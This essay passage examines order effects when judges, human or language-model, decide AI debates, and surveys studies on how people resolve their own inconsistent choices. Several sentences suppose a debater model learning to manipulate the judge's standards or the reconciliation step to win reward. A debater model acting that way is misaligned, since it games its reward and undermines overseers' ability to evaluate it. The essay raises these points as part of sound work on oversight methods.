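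If Keep speaks first, the judge finishes at 80% on traffic, because Ban's speech sets that figure last. If Ban speaks first, the judge reaches 80% and then hears Keep's criticism of the model. By then they think the chance that traffic would fall is 94% if the model is reliable and 50% if it isn't, so they finish at

0.94 × 0.3 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.63

The two orders lead to different beliefs, although the judge has followed the rule correctly both times. However, the calculation assumes that Ban's speech takes the judge to 80% even when they have just learned to doubt the model. If the speech relies on the model, a sensible judge who already doubts the model would find it less convincing. The two orders then don't supply the same evidence, and the beliefs differ because of how we have described the speeches. Horne and Livengood raise a similar puzzle about a child who sees her mother laugh and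 then scowl. The child may have seen two separate events or a single change of mood, and the opposite change would mean something different.

Whether to cancel order effects is a matter of judgment, because cancelling them may also remove some of the judge's understanding. The order gap in the car ban may still be unreasonable, since a judge who was simply tired by the second speech would also have one.

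### When reflection ends in more than one place

There may be no single verdict that a judge with unlimited time would reach. Rawls accepted that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles they settle on. Carlsmith argues that this is a problem for any view that defines a person's values by what they would think under ideal conditions. Someone who read every book and had every relevant experience might still end up with different values depending on the order. This often happens in real life, as when meeting one person leads someone to new books, new friends and eventually a new outlook.

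Suppose the judge spends a month thinking about the car ban. If they start with Ban's speech, they come to see streets mainly as places where people live, and every later argument seems to confirm it. If they start with Keep's speech, they come to see streets mainly as a way to reach work, shops and relatives. Either way, they finish with a firm view. They know they might have reached the other one, but they aren't inclined to adopt it. If 56% of the possible paths end with Ban, the average verdict is 0.56. It would also be 0.56 if every path left the judge largely undecided but slightly in favour of Ban. When every path ends in a firm view, the average describes how the end points are spread, and the judge doesn't hold it as an opinion on any path.

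The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests a more informative way to deal with conflicting equilibria. When two people have reflected carefully and still disagree, each can look for the point where their reasoning diverged. Perhaps they started with different judgments, considered different principles, or chose differently when a principle and a judgment conflicted. One of them may then see a mistake. If neither does, Scanlon thinks that both views may be equally justified. The developers could likewise look for the argument at which the judge's two paths separated, which they could not learn from an average.

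Carlsmith also explains why the judge's approval of the verdict at the end isn't enough. A novel might turn altruists into egoists without containing any false statement or faulty argument. Afterwards, these readers would probably say that it opened their eyes, though beforehand they might have called it brainwashing. Almost any process that changes people's values can win their approval afterwards, because they judge it by their new values. A debater whose reward depends on the judge's vote could learn to change the judge's standards along with the vote. It is therefore useful to know whether the judge would have approved of the process beforehand, as well as whether they approve of the result afterwards.

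Reflection might also converge, at least on some things. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. Similarly, the judge might conclude on every path of reflection that ambulances must be able to enter the city centre, even if different paths led to different conclusions about private cars. Stable verdicts are an attempt to find such points of agreement. But two orders of a short debate are a tiny sample of the ways someone could think about a question, so a verdict that is the same in both could still change after a month of thought.

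Carlsmith concludes that people can't settle what they value by predicting what an ideal version of themselves would say, and that at some point they have to choose. If this is right, then on some value questions the judge has no existing verdict for the developers to find, whether or not order affects the judge's answer.

### Which defence suits which target

Averaged and stable verdicts don't involve asking the judge directly for endorsement, as a reconciled verdict does, so they need more modest justifications, each of which works for only some uses.

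One reply is that people can endorse a fair procedure without endorsing everything it produces. Voters who lose an election usually accept the winner's right to govern while thinking that the result was a mistake. Scanlon makes a related point about reflection, that believing someone has reflected conscientiously doesn't commit us to the principles they reach. This reply suits the averaged verdict when developers use it as a reward, because the reward has to be fair to Ban and Keep, and giving each side the first position equally often removes one source of unfairness. The reply is weaker when a model learns to predict averaged verdicts and then advises a city. The council wants to know whether to ban cars, but "Ban wins 56% of the time if a coin decides the order" only describes the results of the procedure.

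For a model that predicts verdicts, a better reply is that an average close to one half can accurately show that the judge is unsettled. This works if the developers keep the average as a probability and also store the two verdicts it came from, since the average alone can hide a large difference between them. The city could then see that the judge's support for a ban was fragile and try a temporary ban first. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* would count this as a success, because it considers an AI system aligned if the system recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work out acceptably either way.

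The defence of stable verdicts is that saying nothing is better than inventing a view. This is most convincing when reflection has several end points, because the judge then has no single view to report. Reporting only stable verdicts also avoids the contradictions that majority verdicts can produce, as long as the judge is consistent within each order, but it doesn't protect against a stable prejudice. The same essay recommends inaction or further deliberation as a fallback when people disagree, though it notes that a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other. The car ban is less urgent, but waiting for a stable verdict still favours Keep's side, because the cars stay in the city centre in the meantime.

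## Asking judges to resolve their own reversals

Nobody has yet told the judge of the car ban that their verdict changed with the order. To get a reconciled verdict, the developers tell the judge about the reversal and ask them to resolve it, though how they ask can influence the answer.

### The procedure

The judge reads the finished speeches with Ban first, votes and writes a brief reason. They then do the same with Keep first. If the votes differ, the developers show the judge both records, explain that only the order changed, and ask whether both verdicts can stand. A judge who says no chooses one verdict and explains why.

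A judge can reasonably say yes. If the developers changed the wording, the judge may decide that the two versions are different questions, and the developers should then treat them that way. If they changed only the order, a yes most likely means that the judge finds the sides too close to separate, so each side gets half a point.

Developers can use the judges' answers as rewards, or train a model to predict those answers and use that model to decide other debates. The judges' written reasons can also show that a verdict rests on a misreading.

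If judges keep the verdicts that already match, this procedure changes the reward only when there is a reversal. Write s for the chance that Ban wins in both orders, r for the chance of a reversal, and ρ for the share of reversals that the judge resolves in Ban's favour, counting an unresolved one as half. Ban's reward is then, on average,

s + ρ × r

With one vote in each order of the car ban debate, s is 0.28 and r is 0.56. If ρ is one half, Ban's reward is 0.56, the same as its averaged verdict. Averaging therefore amounts to assuming that the judge would resolve half of the reversals in favor of each side. Depending on ρ, the reward could be from 0.28 to 0.84, and Ban wins if ρ is above 0.39.

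The target also affects what Ban learns to write. The steady case from earlier, with its traffic counts and extra buses, earns 0.60 if judges split its reversals evenly. The vivid case, with the child cycling to school, causes more reversals and earns more than 0.60 only if judges resolve at least 43% of them for Ban. A judge who realises that the opening scene swayed them may well side with Ban less often than that. But Ban could learn to write in ways that influence the reconciliation, for example by telling the judge to trust their first impression.

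### Who resolves the reversal

With human judges, the developers could leave a few weeks between the two hearings. They could also give both records to a second person, who has no earlier vote to defend. But this person may weigh quiet streets against the plumber's trouble differently from the first judge, so on a value question their answer is more like a third vote than a correction of the first two.

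If the judge is a language model, the developers can collect the two verdicts from separate copies, then give a third copy both transcripts and both verdicts. The third copy sees the earlier verdicts only as text in its prompt. To test how much this text affects the decision, the developers can falsely tell some copies that both verdicts were for Keep. If those copies choose Keep much more often than the others, they are relying more on the reported verdicts than on the arguments.

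Showing both transcripts also creates a new order. If the judge reads the Ban-first transcript first, the sequence is Ban, Keep, Keep, Ban, which gives Ban both the first and the last word. Swapping the transcripts gives both to Keep. The developers should use each arrangement half the time.

### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

The closest model for this procedure comes from research on retirement savings. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investment choices in several frames. One frame might show a gamble in two stages, and another the same gamble as a single set of odds. When a student chose differently in two frames, the researchers used software to show both choices on one screen, in random positions, and ask whether the situations were different enough to justify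 different choices. Students who thought the choices should match then picked the one that better represented their preference, though they could still keep both choices or switch both.

As a placebo, the software asked the same questions about some pairs of choices that already matched. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs to match, but changed only 1.9% of the consistent ones. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

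One kind of inconsistency didn't become rarer. Some students chose differently late in an investment plan depending on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The procedure evidently let students disagree with the researchers about what counts as inconsistent. When students kept an inconsistent pair, they most often said that the situations were different enough (57%) or that some of the options were equally good (25%).

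The students removed most of their contradictions within a session, but they still often made different choices a few weeks apart. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5% of choices matched between sessions before reconsideration and 77.7% after it.

Their reasons for revising are also ambiguous. In 46% of revisions they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for consistency, arguing that thinking had helped people understand their preferences. But in a debate, the second answer could also come from a judge whose values had shifted during the procedure, and Carlsmith's example of the persuasive novel shows why that judge's approval afterwards isn't enough.

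### When people accept the rule they broke

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. The 110 participants, mostly students, saw six standard rules for choosing between gambles. One was that anyone who chooses A over B, and B over C, should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made according to the rule or make it themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They then broke the rules they had accepted about as often as people who had not accepted them.

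The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. For comparison, the researchers included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the example above. Participants accepted these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. The table shows what people did when their choices broke a rule they had accepted. In the few remaining cases, they changed their choices and dropped the rule, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

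| Rule | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Always make the same choice between A and B | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| All six opposite rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |

The rule about always making the same choice is closest to what a debate judge breaks when their verdict changes with the order. It led to the highest rate of revision, and nobody resolved a conflict by dropping the rule alone, though there were only 52 conflicts.

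Independence roughly means that something two gambles have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. People also resisted this principle in an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974), who asked them to choose between gambles, gave them an argument for the choice they had not made, and let them choose again. Few revised their choices, and the most common pattern of choices still violated independence. The experiment had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical, but the result has held up in a larger sample with real money at stake.

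In a second experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments on both sides before they chose. People found the argument against the principle more convincing in both problems, even though most followed the principle in one of the two. What people say about a principle and what they choose can therefore be poor guides to each other. If a judge defends a reversal, the developers shouldn't assume the judge has misunderstood.

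### Reflection without seeing a reversal

Asking judges to think carefully before they vote would be simpler, but it may do little to reduce order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two dilemmas about a runaway boxcar. In one, called Switch, someone diverts the boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing or dropping a person into its path.

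Half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the dilemmas affected them just as much. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

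The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers no less than the other academics, and it affected philosophers who said they already had stable opinions no less than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both dilemmas the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

Fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect, and each participant saw the dilemmas in only one order, so nobody could examine their own reversal. The experiment doesn't show that reconciliation would fail, but it suggests that careful, well-trained judges who expect to be consistent will still need to see their reversals.

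Order might also affect the reasons judges give. In a 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the general principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect when the dilemmas came in one order, but 46% did in the other. The 2015 experiment found no such difference among philosophers (62% and 59%), so the evidence is mixed. If the effect is real, a judge could defend a verdict with a principle they hold only because of the order.

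### How far this carries over to debates about values

Judges should find it easier to see that the order of two speeches is irrelevant than that a two-stage gamble is the same as a single set of odds. They will probably agree that their verdicts should match, as people did with the rule about always making the same choice, but deciding which verdict to keep is harder. Someone choosing between gambles can see everything relevant on one screen, while the judge of the car ban has to remember several pages of argument and weigh quiet streets against other people's mobility. The experiments are therefore better evidence that judges will want to remove a reversal than that they will keep the better verdict.

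The boxcar dilemmas are closer to value questions, but their order effects came from showing people two different cases rather than the same arguments in a different order. People may have learned something about the second case from the first, which Horne and Livengood would call an updating effect. None of these experiments included advocates who gained from winning. Over a long training run, a debater could learn which arguments judges still accept after reconsidering them, whether or not those arguments are good.

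### Pressure and suggestion

Judges who learn that they have contradicted themselves may choose a side just to avoid looking foolish. The placebo in the savings experiment doesn't rule this out, because students who saw a matching pair had nothing to be embarrassed about. The opposite rules, which the researchers designed to be unappealing, are a better test. People changed their choices to fit these rules in 20% of conflicts.

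Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence and its opposite on 500 people online. Whichever rule people had accepted and then broken, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. The researchers attribute the similarity between the two rates partly to noisier choices online, and the people who accepted the opposite rule tended to understand the instructions less well. Even so, someone who saw only the rate for independence would probably have taken it as a sign that people endorsed the rule.

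The developers could run a similar test with debates. They could find judges who voted to ban cars from the city centre but against banning them from the whole city, and show those judges their two verdicts in the format used for reversals. The verdicts are compatible, so if many judges change one to match the other, the procedure is pushing them towards consistency for its own sake.

Small details in the instructions may also influence the answer. The savings software told students that they had chosen one option in one question, "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and", because "but" hints at an error. Personal discussion carries a greater risk of influence. MacCrimmon (1968) talked through the rules of rational choice with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices ended up following them. Later researchers worried that the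 experimenter might have steered the executives. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that both main approaches in this field involve some "education" or "preaching".

The developers could also ask judges for their reasons. Benjamin and colleagues review two studies in which writing down reasons before choosing reduced or removed framing effects. But they also cite evidence that giving reasons can make people worse at decisions that depend on feelings. The developers could avoid some of this risk by asking for reasons only after the judge has decided which verdict to keep.

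### When the order of the verdicts matters

A judge might keep whichever verdict appears first on the screen. The developers can measure this by randomising the positions and comparing how often judges resolve reversals for Ban when that verdict is on top and when it is below. Suppose they do so 65% of the time when it is on top and 45% when it is below. This 20-point gap is smaller than the original order gap of 37.5 points, so the judges are less sensitive to order than before, but order still affects them. The developers could average the two figures to get a ρ of 0.55. This would make the reward order-invariant, but only by averaging again at a later stage.

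Researchers should also randomise which order of the debate the judge hears first. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the judge prefers whatever is at the top of the screen or is reluctant to give up the earlier verdict.

Reconciliation is also slow. Students in the savings experiment were paid $40.25 per session and took about an hour to complete each survey, even though they were looking at simple diagrams. Someone reading whole debates would get through far fewer questions. Tired judges may also stop trying to resolve conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. The figure rose more clearly, from 33% to 65%, in a version that charged people $1 to make a choice themselves. Reconciled verdicts from people are therefore probably most useful on a small sample, as a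 check on the cheaper targets.

### Testing the cheaper targets

Benjamin and colleagues ran a similar check, looking among their frames for one in which people's first choices predicted their reconsidered choices well. Such a frame could have replaced the whole procedure, but they found none. People didn't even tend to move towards the choices they had made in simpler frames.

Two older experiments in their review are slightly more encouraging for averaging. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and Druckman (2001) described a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who chose the risky option was between the shares for each description alone. But it was not necessarily halfway between them, and neither experiment asked the same person to choose under each description.

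For debates, the developers could start with a language model judge and 400 value questions. They would collect several votes in each order and set aside one from each order to show the judge. The other votes would supply the averaged and stable verdicts, so that the verdicts shown to the judge are not also part of the prediction. The judge would then reconsider every question, including those where the two votes shown match, with the positions of the records randomised.

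Overall agreement between the averaged verdict and the judge's final answer would be misleading. Suppose the two votes match on 240 questions, and the judge keeps 98% of these matching verdicts. If the averaged verdict picks the same side on all 240 but does no better than chance on the 160 reversals, it still agrees with the judge's final answer on 79% of the questions. Agreement on the stable verdicts alone would be even higher, because people rarely change choices that already match. A judge with a firm prejudice against drivers would also pass easily, since they would have no reversals to resolve.

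The developers should therefore look at the 160 reversals separately. If the averaged verdict picks the side the judge keeps on 96 of them, it is right 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. On some of these questions, a clear majority of the other votes will still favor the same side in both orders, because the reversal the judge saw was due to chance. Those questions would be a fair test of stable verdicts.

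A score of 60% is hard to interpret unless the developers know how repeatable the reconciled verdicts are. They can measure this by giving the same records to a fresh copy of the judge. If the two copies agree on 70% of the reversals, no method can predict the reconciled verdict from the question alone more than about 82% of the time. The averaged verdict's score of 60% would then be about a third of the way from chance to the best possible score.

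If the judge usually resolves reversals in favour of the side with the higher average, averaging picks the right winner but makes the margin too small. If the judge usually keeps the verdict from one particular order, the developers have a reason to use only that order. If the judge's answers are barely repeatable, the judge may have no settled view.

A test with people would need a delay between hearings and far fewer questions. It would also let the developers check the reconciled verdicts. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed reconsidered choices are closer to what people really prefer, and suggest checking them against later real-life choices. The developers could invite the judges back a month later to hear new debaters argue about the car ban. If the reconciled verdicts predict the new votes no better than the original verdicts, reconciliation has probably made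 the judges' answers more consistent without bringing them closer to a lasting view.
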